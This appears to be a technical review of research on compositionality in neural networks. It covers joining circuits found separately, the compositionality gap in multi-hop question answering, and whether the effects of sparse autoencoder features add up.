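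The circuit has one branch for the symbols and another for the operation, much like the separate subroutines that Lepori and colleagues look for. But the branches are not fully separate, because one of the heads in step 3, which links colours to symbols in the example of S, also helps to link them in step 2. Masking whole heads would therefore make the two branches look partly entangled, although the shared head seems to do the same job in both steps. Sharing the head in this way looks like the reuse that Csordás and colleagues failed to find in their addition networks.

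Tang and colleagues did most of this work by hand, and they don't know whether larger models contain circuits that are as easy to follow.

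## Can circuits found separately be joined to perform a new task?

A circuit is a set of internal components that largely accounts for a model's behaviour on one task. Two circuits that each work alone can still fail when joined. Suppose one circuit identifies an object's colour and another turns colours into words. If the first represents blue as 1 and the second treats 1 as red, together they will label a blue object "red".

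Joining circuits also avoids a weakness of mask training, which can create a function that the full network never used. If researchers train masks only for the individual subtasks, that training can't have fitted the circuits to the combined task.

### Finding, joining and comparing circuits

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) search for circuits among a model's activations, the values its units take for a given input. They train masks much as Lepori and colleagues did, but over activations instead of weights, and they reward masks that keep the output close to the full model's. They replace each discarded activation with its average over examples of the task. To join two circuits, they take the union, which keeps every activation that either circuit keeps.

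They use two scores for overlap:

- intersection over union (IoU) = components in both circuits / components in at least one
- intersection over minimum (IoM) = components in both circuits / components in the smaller circuit

Suppose a model has 1,000 activations, circuit A keeps 200, circuit B keeps 300, and they share 100. The union has 400, so IoU is 100 / 400 = 0.25 and IoM is 100 / 200 = 0.5. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 60 activations, which gives an IoU of 0.14 and an IoM of 0.3, so an overlap score needs to be compared with a random baseline.

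Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit's output matches the full model's. It is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their output probabilities, where the divergence is scaled to run from 0 to 1. If the full model gives the letter A a probability of 1, and the circuit gives A and B 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.31 and faithfulness is 0.69. A circuit that splits its probability evenly between two letters can thus score fairly well, so it helps that Mondorf and colleagues also report accuracy, the share of outputs that are entirely correct.

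### Ten ways to edit a string

Mondorf and colleagues trained a transformer with 58 million parameters on PCFG SET, the string-editing task of Hupkes and colleagues, and then looked for a circuit for each of its ten operations. Six operations apply to a single string:

| Operation | Result for ABCD |
|---|---|
| copy | ABCD |
| echo | ABCDD |
| repeat | ABCDABCD |
| reverse | DCBA |
| swap | DBCA |
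| shift | BCDA |

The other four operations take two strings and either join them or delete one. The full model got 83% to 100% of the commands right, depending on the operation. Every circuit had a faithfulness of at least 0.90 on its own operation.

Most pairs of circuits had an IoU between 0.20 and 0.30. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift overlapped more, with IoUs of 0.36 to 0.42. The copy circuit was the smallest and was mostly contained in the others. The echo, repeat and swap circuits could also copy, but the copy circuit could not echo, repeat or swap, even though repeating a string only requires copying it twice. When given swap commands, the copy circuit had a faithfulness of 0.64 over all letters but only 0.01 on the letters where copying and swapping give different results.

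These overlaps are larger than expected by chance if activations are picked at random from the whole model. The copy and repeat circuits keep about 13% and 20% of the activations, and random sets of those sizes would have an IoU of about 0.09. But the single-string circuits all keep very little of certain parts of the model, such as the feed-forward layers that help write the output. Random sets with the same number of activations in each part would overlap more than sets picked from the whole model, and Mondorf and colleagues don't report this baseline.

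#### One task can have many circuits

Low overlap doesn't show that two circuits do different things. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that complete sentences such as "When Ann and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", where the answer is "Ann". They penalised each search for reusing connections from circuits already found. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both had perfect accuracy but shared only 96 connections. Random sets of those sizes would share about 46. After 20 searches, only 11 of the 7,382 connections in use appeared in every circuit.

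By contrast, Mondorf and colleagues found exactly the same circuit for one operation in five searches with different random seeds. But their method is deterministic apart from details such as the order of the data, so the agreement doesn't rule out other circuits that work equally well. They found notably different circuits when they set the unused activations to zero instead of to their averages.

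High overlap can be just as misleading. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five language models. When circuits were built from whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, those for different tasks had an average IoU of 0.56, while those found for the same task by two different methods averaged only 0.23. With the method that gave the higher overlap, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Circuits built from individual neurons, which are closer to those of Mondorf and colleagues, were much more specific to their tasks, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next.

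An intervention can provide better evidence of reuse than a list of shared components. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo (2023) found that the circuit for the task with names shared about 78% of its attention heads with a circuit for questions about coloured objects. Merullo then adjusted four heads in the coloured-objects circuit to make it behave like the circuit for names. Later heads changed as expected from the circuit for names.

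### What the unions gained and lost

When Mondorf and colleagues combined circuits, some of the unions did much better at an operation than either circuit alone. On echo commands, the repeat circuit got 6% right, the reverse circuit 0%, and their union 78%. On shift commands, the swap circuit got 7% right, the reverse circuit 0%, and their union 33%.

The unions often did worse on operations that one of the circuits already performed well alone. This table shows accuracy before and after joining for three of these cases.

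| Union | First circuit's operation | Second circuit's operation | A gain elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| swap + repeat | 94% → 84% | 86% → 0% | reverse: 27% and 12% alone, 56% joined |
| reverse + echo | 96% → 80% | 93% → 6% | swap: 1% and 8% alone, 27% joined |
| shift + echo | 95% → 56% | 93% → 46% | copy: 16% and 83% alone, 94% joined |

In each row, the first circuit's operation survives better than the second's. The order matters because Mondorf and colleagues fix everything outside the union at its average for the first operation. The repeat circuit was fitted using the averages for repeat commands, but its union with the swap circuit uses the averages for swap commands. Some of the fall from 86% to 0% may therefore come from the changed averages rather than a conflict between the circuits. Running the repeat circuit alone with the swap averages would show how much.

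Mondorf and colleagues take the gains as a sign of some modularity. But carrying out the two operations in turn would not produce the new abilities. Repeating and reversing ABCD gives DCBADCBA in either order, whereas echo gives ABCDD. Swapping and reversing it gives ACBD, whereas shift gives BCDA. They suggest that a union may instead move the first circuit's activations into a range where the model performs some other operation it has learned. That seems plausible, since the full model gets 99.9% of echo commands right.

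The jump to 78% on echo may also be less significant than it looks. The repeat circuit already copies a string correctly 90% of the time, and echo requires only one more letter. Accuracy counts only perfect answers, so a circuit that gets everything right except the ending scores zero, and a small correction can look like a new ability.

### Two-step arithmetic

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, chose a task that clearly combines two simpler ones. To calculate (61 − 45) × 45, a model can first subtract and then multiply. They found one circuit for addition and subtraction, another for multiplication and division, and a third for the two-step problems. They ranked the connections in each circuit by their estimated influence on the answer, and counted how many of the top connections in the union of the first two circuits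 also ranked at the top of the third.

| Circuits compared | Shared among top 100 | Top 500 | Top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| union and two-step | 69 | 259 | 470 |
| addition/subtraction and multiplication/division | 51 | 187 | 357 |
| addition/subtraction and number sequences | 42 | 156 | 286 |

The union of the subtask circuits resembles the two-step circuit more than the circuits in the other rows resemble each other, though more than half of the top 1,000 connections still differ. But the other rows compare single circuits, while the union can draw its top connections from two. A fairer control would compare the two-step circuit with the union of the circuits for addition and number sequences. It would also help to compare the two-step circuit with each of its subtask circuits separately.

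Wang and colleagues also used the union to guide further training. They trained with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model's layers, and gave larger matrices to the five layers where the circuit's connections changed most during training. Before this training, the model solved 0.9% of the two-step problems. Its accuracy rose to 67.2% when they chose the five layers using the two-step circuit, 65.5% when they used the union, and 62.3% when they chose the layers at random. Giving large matrices to every layer reached 64.7% but required more than twice as many trainable parameters.

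The comparison with random layers suggests that the union identifies useful layers to train, but choosing five layers requires far less information than doing the calculation. Wang and colleagues conclude that the combined circuits can effectively represent the circuit for the two-step task. However, they never ran the union on a two-step problem, so their results don't show whether the two circuits can pass 16 from the subtraction to the multiplication.

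### Thirty-nine circuits in a speech model

In *CircuitTree*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) joined many more circuits, all from HuBERT, a transformer that processes recorded speech. They used recordings of 20 English speakers saying syllables with one consonant and one vowel, in either order. For each of 15 vowels and 24 consonants, they found a circuit that detects whether a syllable contains that sound.

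A simple union of two vowel circuits did much worse than the same circuits run independently. Wei and colleagues attribute this to two problems. Some circuits keep 2% to 3% of the weights and others 15% to 20%, so the denser circuit dominates the union. A component that one circuit needs can also interfere with the other.

Their method deals with the first problem by scaling each matrix in each circuit. The scaling factor is the geometric mean of the circuits' densities (the share of the matrix each one keeps) divided by the circuit's own density. If two circuits keep 2% and 18% of a matrix, the geometric mean is √(0.02 × 0.18) = 6%. The sparse circuit gets a factor of 6 / 2 = 3 and the dense one gets 6 / 18 = 1/3.

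To limit interference, the method tries a union at each matrix in turn. It accepts the union only if no circuit's F1 score, which penalises both missed sounds and false alarms, falls more than 0.02 below what that circuit scores on its own. Otherwise the circuits keep separate versions of that matrix.

The method merges circuits in pairs, then the pairs into groups of four, and so on. A tree records which matrices each group shares, so if a later merge fails, the circuits keep the matrices they already share. With this schedule, the merged vowel circuits identified the right vowel 81.8% of the time, compared with 82.3% for the unmerged circuits and 77.9% when Wei and colleagues added one vowel at a time. The full HuBERT model reached 86.4%.

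When the system transcribes a whole syllable, a separate circuit determines whether the consonant or the vowel comes first. The merged vowel and consonant circuits then identify the two sounds, and a fixed template puts them in order. The system transcribed 64.8% of syllables correctly, compared with 66.0% without merging. All sounds of a given type shared 30.3% of the matrices, and 99.5% of the matrices were shared by at least some sounds.

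Together, the merged circuits can name a complete syllable, which none of the 39 circuits can do alone. But the unmerged circuits do this slightly better with the same template, so the new capability doesn't come from merging. Each circuit still performs its original task on one sound, and the template combines the outputs outside the network. Wei and colleagues made dozens of circuits share most of their matrices with little loss of accuracy, which is evidence that the circuits are compatible. But no circuit has to use another's result, whereas in the arithmetic task multiplication must use the result of subtraction.

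### Combination, containment or restoration

When the union of two circuits performs a new task, the circuits may be combining their functions. But one of them may already have been able to do the task alone, or the union may just restore more of a model that could already do it.

Running each circuit alone on the new task, as Mondorf and colleagues did, shows whether one of them could already do it. The union of the repeat and reverse circuits copies strings with 80% accuracy, but the repeat circuit alone reaches 90%, so the union's accuracy is not evidence that the circuits combined their abilities. On the echo task, the separate circuits scored 6% and 0%, so neither could already do it.

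Restoration is harder to rule out because a union is almost always larger than either circuit. In the example with 1,000 activations, joining B to A increases the number of activations from 200 to 400. A control is to add 200 random activations to A from the 600 that belong to neither circuit, matching B's number in each layer and type of component. Repeating this many times would show how much accuracy comes from size alone. If A and B together score 78%, an average of 75% with random additions would mean that which activations are added hardly matters, whereas an average of 5% would mean that B contributes something specific.

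Mondorf et al., Wang et al., and Wei et al. report no such test. Wang et al. used random layers as a control for training, not for joining circuits. Li and Subramani used random sets matched in size and type, but they removed them from the full model to see whether removing a circuit does more damage than removing the same number of other components.

The losses in Mondorf and colleagues' unions are consistent with restoration, because a partly restored model can do worse than a small circuit even though it is more complete. For example, it may include only one of two components whose effects cancel out in the full model. The same union could therefore lose one operation and regain another without combining any functions.

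Random additions may also be too easy to beat. Chen and colleagues found that three connections, out of roughly 32,500, were enough for 86.7% accuracy on the task with names. A second circuit might help because it contains a few generally useful connections like these, which a random set would usually miss. A stricter control would add a circuit for an unrelated operation. If the repeat circuit did as well on echo when joined with the shift circuit as with the reverse circuit, the reverse circuit's function would not explain the result. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) tests whether a circuit contains redundant connections. Applied to a union, this test could show whether the new task needs most of both circuits or only a small piece of one.

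Showing directly that two circuits combine requires a task whose answer depends on applying both functions in a known order. In PCFG SET, swapping ABCD and then echoing the result gives DBCAA, which neither operation produces alone. Mondorf and colleagues trained their model on commands that nest operations this way, but they report the accuracy of circuit unions only on single operations. An experimenter could run the union of the swap and echo circuits on nested commands, then disable the components that only the swap circuit contributed. If the circuits work together as expected, the answer should change to ABCDD, the echo of the unswapped string.

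Restoration could not explain a union of circuits succeeding at a task that the full model fails. Before further training, Wang and colleagues' model failed almost all two-step problems, with 0.9% accuracy, but reached 18.3% on addition and subtraction and 39.75% on multiplication and division. A union that solved many of the two-step problems would therefore have to do something that the full model did not.

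## When a model knows both steps of a problem, does it carry them out in turn?

One way to find the birth year of the director of *Cape Fear* is to recall that Martin Scorsese directed the film and then that he was born in 1942. A language model may answer each step correctly when asked separately and still get the combined question wrong. It may also get the combined question right without identifying the director along the way.

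Press and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, introduced the compositionality gap, mentioned earlier, to measure how often the first of these happens:

gap = (questions with both steps right but the combined answer wrong) / (questions with both steps right)

The table shows invented answers from a model that has to name the capital of the country where a landmark stands.

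| Landmark | Which country is it in? | What is that country's capital? | Combined question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machu Picchu | Peru | Lima | Lima |
| Petra | Jordan | Amman | Amman |
| Taj Mahal | India | New Delhi | India (wrong) |
| Lake Bled | Slovenia | Bratislava (wrong) | Bratislava (wrong) |
| Taq-i Kisra | Iran (wrong) | Baghdad | Baghdad |

The model gets both steps right for the first three landmarks and fails one of the three combined questions, so the gap is 1/3, or 33%. The mistake about Lake Bled doesn't count, because the model can't name Slovenia's capital. The success with Taq-i Kisra, a ruin in Iraq, doesn't count either. The model places the ruin in Iran, so it probably just associates the name with Baghdad.

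Such an association could also explain a correct answer when the model knows both steps, which would make the gap too small. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "United States" because the training data often mentions Johansson and the United States together. Yang and colleagues therefore leave out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

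Stopping at the intermediate answer, as the model did with the Taj Mahal, is a common mistake. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes a test of three small models on 20 two-step questions. Qwen3-1.7B got every individual step right but only 12 of the 20 combined questions, a gap of 40 percentage points. A typical error was to answer "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

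### The gap on eighteen tasks

Press and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, extended the test to newer models and 18 tasks, including these five:

| First step | Second step | Example |
|---|---|---|
| find the antonym | translate into Spanish | bogus → authentic → auténtico |
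| name the film's director | give the director's birth year | Cape Fear → Martin Scorsese → 1942 |
| name the landmark's country | name its capital | Taq-i Kisra → Iraq → Baghdad |
| add 100 | double | 922 → 1022 → 2044 |
| remove the last letter | reverse | responsible → responsibl → lbisnopser |

Each prompt contains ten solved examples followed by a new input. The examples show only inputs and final answers, so the model has to infer the task from them. With Llama 3 (3 billion parameters), the gap ranged from 20% to 100% across tasks.

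Khandelwal and Pavlick then compared more models on four of the tasks, with 100 examples of each. The last two rows compare an ordinary model with one of the same generation that reasons in writing before it answers.

| Models compared | Gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters | 72% → 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters | 74% → 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 41% → 31% |
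| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 49% → 18% |

Larger models had smaller gaps, but the improvement slowed with size. The instruction-tuned Llama model with 405 billion parameters did no better than the one with 70 billion.

Part of the gap may come from the prompts. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster as models got larger, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model came much closer to closing it. Without an instruction, a model shown film titles paired with years might give the year of release because the task is unclear, even if it could combine the two steps.

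### Reading the intermediate answer

Khandelwal and Pavlick also wanted to know how models get the combined answer when they succeed. A transformer divides text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer revises a vector for every token. After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this matrix to the vectors from earlier layers, which shows what the model would output if it stopped at that layer.

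They looked for the intermediate answer in every layer and recorded its reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by its position in the list of scores. For example, if "authentic" ranks 900th in an early layer, rises to 2nd, and then drops to 40th as "auténtico" overtakes it, its highest reciprocal rank is 1/2. They used this maximum to measure how strongly the intermediate answer appears.

This analysis includes only examples where the model got every step and the combined answer right. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 12 of the 18 tasks had at least ten such examples.

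In the antonym-then-Spanish task, the English antonym appeared before the Spanish word in nearly every example. In the film task, the birth year almost always appeared without any sign of the director. Most examples clearly fit one of these two patterns. In 82% of them, the intermediate answer either reached first or second place or never made the top ten. The task of adding 100 and doubling had a more even mixture of the two. Khandelwal and Pavlick conclude that the model has two mechanisms, a compositional one that computes the intermediate answer on the way and a direct one that goes straight from the question to the final answer.

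#### Accuracy and geometry

The mechanism a model uses is a poor predictor of its accuracy. Across 12 tasks, the strength of the intermediate answer explained 22% of the variation in accuracy (r² = 0.22). With this many tasks, r² must reach about 0.33 to be significant at the 5% level, so the result is compatible with no relationship. In four other models, r² ranged from 0.08 to 0.45.

The geometry of the embeddings better predicted how strongly the intermediate answer appeared. Suppose two films have the embeddings (1, 1) and (2, 5), and their directors' birth years have the embeddings (4, 2) and (5, 6). Adding (3, 1) to either film gives the right year, so the model could find the year without first identifying the director. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick found the single shift that best led from inputs to final answers on 100 examples, then used cosine similarity to measure how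 well it worked on the rest. The better the shift worked, the weaker the intermediate answer tended to be (r² = 0.65). For the other four models, r² ranged from 0.61 to 0.75.

This suggests a model composes when it has no simple direct route. But the cosine similarity may be high only because the vectors for different years are similar. Repeating the test with shuffled answers, as Guo and colleagues did for sentence embeddings, would show how much of the fit depends on the pairing of inputs with answers. The relationship was also weaker (r² = 0.30) when Khandelwal and Pavlick replaced the logit lens with a method that inserts a vector into a prompt designed to make the model repeat words.

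#### Moving an intermediate answer between tasks

To test whether the model uses the intermediate answers, Khandelwal and Pavlick moved vectors between tasks that share a step. For example, in one run the model has to translate the antonym of "bogus" into Spanish. In another, it has to translate the antonym of "philosophical" into German, where the intermediate answer is "practical" and the final answer is "praktisch". The researchers insert the vector in which "practical" is most visible into the Spanish run. If later layers translate the antonym represented in that vector, the output should move towards "práctico", which neither run would normally produce.

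On average, the score of the original Spanish answer fell by 0.95, while the score of the new Spanish answer (the equivalent of "práctico") rose by 0.20. The rise is good evidence that later layers use the intermediate answer, at least some of the time. But the vector mostly disrupted the original answer. It also raised the score of the German answer by 0.24, so it must have carried either the German answer or something about translating into German.

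The evidence from other tasks was weaker. The effects were smaller in tasks about products and the companies that make them. In the arithmetic tasks, the inserted vector mainly transferred the other run's final answer, which doesn't show that the model used an intermediate one. Still, the effects were clearly larger in examples where the logit lens had detected an intermediate answer, which supports the distinction between the two mechanisms.

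### Hidden answers and unused answers

An intermediate answer may be present even if the logit lens can't find it. The lens detects only information already in the form the model uses for its output, and a model could store the director's identity in some other form. Khandelwal and Pavlick also looked only for the first token of each answer. For "authentic" that may be the whole word, but for "Martin Scorsese" it is probably "Martin", a name many people share. Some of the difference between the antonym and film tasks may therefore reflect how easy the intermediate answers are to recognise. The second decoding method gave broadly similar results, but it has the same limitation.

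Other studies support the idea of a direct route. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that models can directly recall the knowledge needed for later steps. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoids shortcuts by teaching models invented facts. It reports that models including GPT-4o could not combine two invented facts without writing out the steps, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they already knew. The second result is strong evidence for composition, since the model can't have seen the answer alongside an invented subject.

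A model may also leave a visible intermediate answer unused. Khandelwal and Pavlick found intermediate answers in many examples where the model got the combined question wrong, and *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the higher layers often fail to use them.

The order of the layers may explain why. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes a circuit that other researchers found in transformers trained on invented facts. The lower layers compute the intermediate answer, and the upper layers use it to look up the final one. If a model can retrieve Scorsese's birth year only in its lower layers, it may identify Scorsese too late to use that fact. Biran and others (2024) found that models resolve the two steps in different layers, and they corrected some failures by copying a vector from a later layer to an earlier one.

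Models do seem more likely to answer an individual question correctly when the intermediate answer is readable at the right point. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) reports on three models that researchers had taught new facts. With several teaching methods, the models answered 36% to 45% of questions correctly when the new intermediate answer was readable in most of the layers that perform the second step, and only 14% to 24% otherwise. The relationship is clearer than the one Khandelwal and Pavlick found across whole tasks. Still, the models got most questions wrong even when the intermediate answer was readable.

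### Models that write out their steps

All this concerns a single pass through the network. If a model writes "Martin Scorsese" before giving the year, the name becomes part of its input, and the next pass can process it from the first layer. A model that can't combine two facts in one pass may therefore combine them easily when it writes out the intermediate answer.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, measured the difference. One of the questions asks who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. The models had to answer immediately:

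| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

For the last two models, the prompt also contained the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, which gave the models extra tokens to process but no useful information. Without the numbers, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%.

Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4 when it had to answer immediately, although it got 99.7% of single steps right. Its gap on two-step questions was therefore at least about 69%. When the same model could write out its reasoning, it got more than 95% of the questions right at every length, so the gap was about 5% or less.

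Newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (Subramani, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on 24 prompts. One of them starts from a city whose airport bears an inventor's name. The model must count the letters in the inventor's surname and then name the chemical element with that atomic number. The table shows how accuracy changed as the description of the city became less direct.

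| Description of the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| the capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| the capital farthest downstream on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| the same, with "Albert Einstein's birth city" for Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol two or three. One possible reason for the difference is that Astra has a looped design, which sends information through the same layers more than once, giving it more chances to look up a fact. Subramani didn't test the steps separately, so these figures are not compositionality gaps. But Astra can surely recall that Einstein was born in Ulm, so the fall from 62% to 20% is probably a failure to combine facts.

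Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Omanic*, tested the steps separately on models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their benchmark has 967 four-step questions, each with four possible answers. When models got every separate step right, they answered about 60% of the combined questions correctly without written reasoning, a gap of about 40%. Written reasoning added 21.9 percentage points, which reduced the gap to about 18%.

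Guessing makes the first gap look smaller than it is. If a model that can't combine the steps picks one of the four options at random, it is right a quarter of the time. A score of 60% then means it combined the steps on only about 47% of the questions, since 0.47 + 0.53/4 = 0.60. Lucky guesses on the single steps make the gap look larger, because the model seems to know facts that it doesn't.

Written reasoning doesn't always help. *When Capabilities Fail to Compose* (2026) tested it on four models, which had to find the relevant part of a recording and answer the question in it. Accuracy on factual questions rose for all four, but accuracy on mathematics questions fell for two.

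### Checking knowledge of every step

A model may answer a single step correctly by luck or because of how the question is worded. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a wrong answer to a combined question as a failure of composition only if the model passes two checks. The model must answer several paraphrases of a question about each fact consistently and correctly, and it must answer each sub-question correctly by itself. Residual composition failure is the share of combined questions that the model gets wrong among those for which it passes both checks.

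Suppose a model answers all the sub-questions correctly for 60 combined questions but gets 30 of the combined questions wrong, a gap of 50%. If the paraphrases show that its knowledge is unstable in 20 cases, including 14 of the failures, removing those cases leaves 40 questions, of which the model fails 16. The residual failure rate is 40%. In the actual experiments, the paraphrase check removed 15% to 44% of the cases and lowered the average failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points.

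Yu and colleagues used 390 questions about the dates of historical events. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had similarly stable knowledge, with scores between 87.7% and 89.9%, but they failed questions about two events at very different rates. Qwen3-8B failed none of 17, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 3 of 25, and DeepHermes-3 failed 9 of 19. The samples are small, and the true failure rate for Qwen3-8B could be almost 20%, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference between Qwen3-8B and DeepHermes-3.

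Failure rates rose steeply with the number of events. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 12% of questions with two events, 70% with four and 81% with eight. However, the two-event questions were easy because their events were more than 50 years apart, while some of the longer questions asked the model to put all the events in order, and four events have 24 possible orders. Failure rates also depended heavily on the kind of question. With four events, Qwen3-8B failed 93% of the ordering questions but only 38% of those that asked which of the events came after a given one, such as the signing of Magna Carta.

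These questions also differ from the film example because finding one date doesn't require knowing another. The model has to recall several facts and compare them, whereas in the film example it needs the first answer to know what to look up next. A model could be good at one kind of question and bad at the other.

Yu and colleagues attribute most of the failures to limited computation while the model generates its answer. Their standard prompt allowed up to four sentences of reasoning. When Qwen3-8B could reason at length, its failure rates for four, six and eight events were only 29%, 19% and 23%. They also traced 28% of the 251 failures they examined to scoring or formatting problems.

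Training on the task helped, but mainly with questions of the lengths used in training. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions with two and four events and rewarded it for correct final answers. Failures on four events fell from 70% to 24%, while failures on eight events fell only from 81% to 74%. Longer training that included questions with eight events reduced failures on those to 36%. The model's knowledge of the facts hardly changed, so the training improved its ability to combine them. But the model apparently didn't learn a procedure that works for any number of events.

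#### Supplying the answers

Another approach is to tell the model the answers to the steps, as Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) did in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* with six models and 354 mathematics problems. They counted a composition gap when a model solved every tested step alone but failed the whole problem even with a list of the steps and their answers. This happened on 33% to 48% of the problems, or 24% to 37% after they removed likely grading errors.

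The title claims more than the test supports, because Wang and colleagues neither tested nor supplied the final step, which combines the earlier results and essentially gives the answer to the whole problem. A model may therefore fail because it can't do that step. The researchers also counted a step as solved if the model got it right in at least one of eight attempts. The percentages describe unusually difficult problems, chosen because a Qwen model had solved the steps but failed the whole problem.

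### Reasoning about two questions at once

In *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measure both how much a model writes and how often it is right. They ask the model to answer two unrelated mathematics questions in one prompt. If it treats the questions separately, the length of its reasoning should be the sum of the lengths for each question alone, and its accuracy on both should be the product of the separate accuracies. For example, if it gets one question right 80% of the time and the other 70%, it should get both right 56% of the time.

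They measure departures from the first rule with a normalised deviation, where C is the average number of tokens of reasoning:

nMAD = sum of |C(both) − C(first) − C(second)| / sum of [C(first) + C(second)]

The sums run over all pairs of questions, and a perfect score is 0. Suppose the questions in one pair take 400 and 600 tokens separately and 1,300 together, and those in another take 500 each separately and 700 together. Each pair is 300 tokens away from its expected total of 1,000, so the score is 600 / 2,000 = 0.3.

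On 250 pairs, ten reasoning models scored between 0.32 and 0.53. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current models lack compositionality. But because the length of a model's reasoning varies between attempts, and they averaged only eight attempts per question, even a model that followed the rule exactly would score above 0. Without an estimate of this noise, it is hard to say how bad a score of 0.32 is.

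The version for accuracy is even harder to interpret. It uses logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, and the scores ranged from 0.69 to 2.37. Suppose a model gets one question right in 8 of 8 attempts, the other in 7 of 8, and both together in 6 of 8. The model is only one correct answer short of the expected 7, but its deviation for this pair is |ln 0.75 − ln 0.875| / |ln 0.875| = 1.15. Models that do well on the separate questions have small denominators, so a few mistakes can give them bad scores. This may be why Qwen3-Next, with 80 billion parameters, scored 1.49, while a model with 1.5 billion scored 0.69.

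Zhang and colleagues also trained models to follow the length rule. They used a larger model to generate several correct solutions to each question and pair, then chose the ones whose lengths came closest to adding up. After training on these, the smallest model's length score improved from 0.53 to 0.31, and its average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 47.6% to 52.4%. Training on randomly chosen correct solutions raised accuracy only to 49.3%, so the choice of solutions mattered, but it is less clear that additivity was the reason. The chosen solutions may have differed in other ways, such as being shorter, which would help on tests that cut off the model's output after 10,240 tokens.

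Neither question in a pair needs the other's answer, so a model could follow both rules perfectly and still be unable to use the name of a film's director to find the director's birth year.

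## Do the effects of internal features add up?

Researchers can also test for additivity inside a network. They remove two internal features separately, then together, and check whether the joint effect on the output equals the sum of the separate effects. If it always does, measuring each feature once is enough to predict the effect of removing any combination.

### Sparse autoencoders

Individual units are a poor choice of feature, because superposition can make one unit respond to several concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) helped to popularise an alternative. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites the activations of one layer as a sum of a few learned directions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write it as:

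z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the original activation vector, z lists how active each feature is, and ĥ is the rebuilt vector. The function σ makes every value in z nonnegative and most of them exactly zero. Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible.

Suppose an SAE has learned the directions (1, 0) for "blue", (0, 1) for "square" and (0.6, 0.8) for "striped". It can rewrite the activation (3, 2) as 3 × blue + 2 × square, and (1.2, 1.6) as 2 × striped. Real SAEs have many more features. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) trained 256 SAEs on the layers and sublayers of Llama-3.1 8B, each with about 32,000 or 128,000 features.

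The rebuilt activation is a sum of parts by design, like the additive reconstructions of embeddings described earlier. But later layers can make one feature's effect depend on another feature.

### Calculating the residual

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measure this dependence with the SAE additivity residual (SAR). They calculate it for one prompt at a time:

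1. Pick the 16 most active features at one layer and one position in the text.
2. Choose a random subset to keep and subtract the other features' contributions from the activation. Leave everything else in place, including whatever the SAE failed to rebuild.
3. Run the remaining layers and record one number, such as the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a wrong one.
4. Repeat this for many subsets, then fit a constant and a fixed effect for each feature, so that their sum predicts the output as well as possible.
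5. Divide the mean squared error of these predictions by the variance of the output.

The result, SAR₁, is the share of the variation that individual effects miss. The table shows two invented cases with two features each.

| Features kept | Output, case 1 | Best sum | Output, case 2 | Best sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| second | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
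| both | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3.5 |

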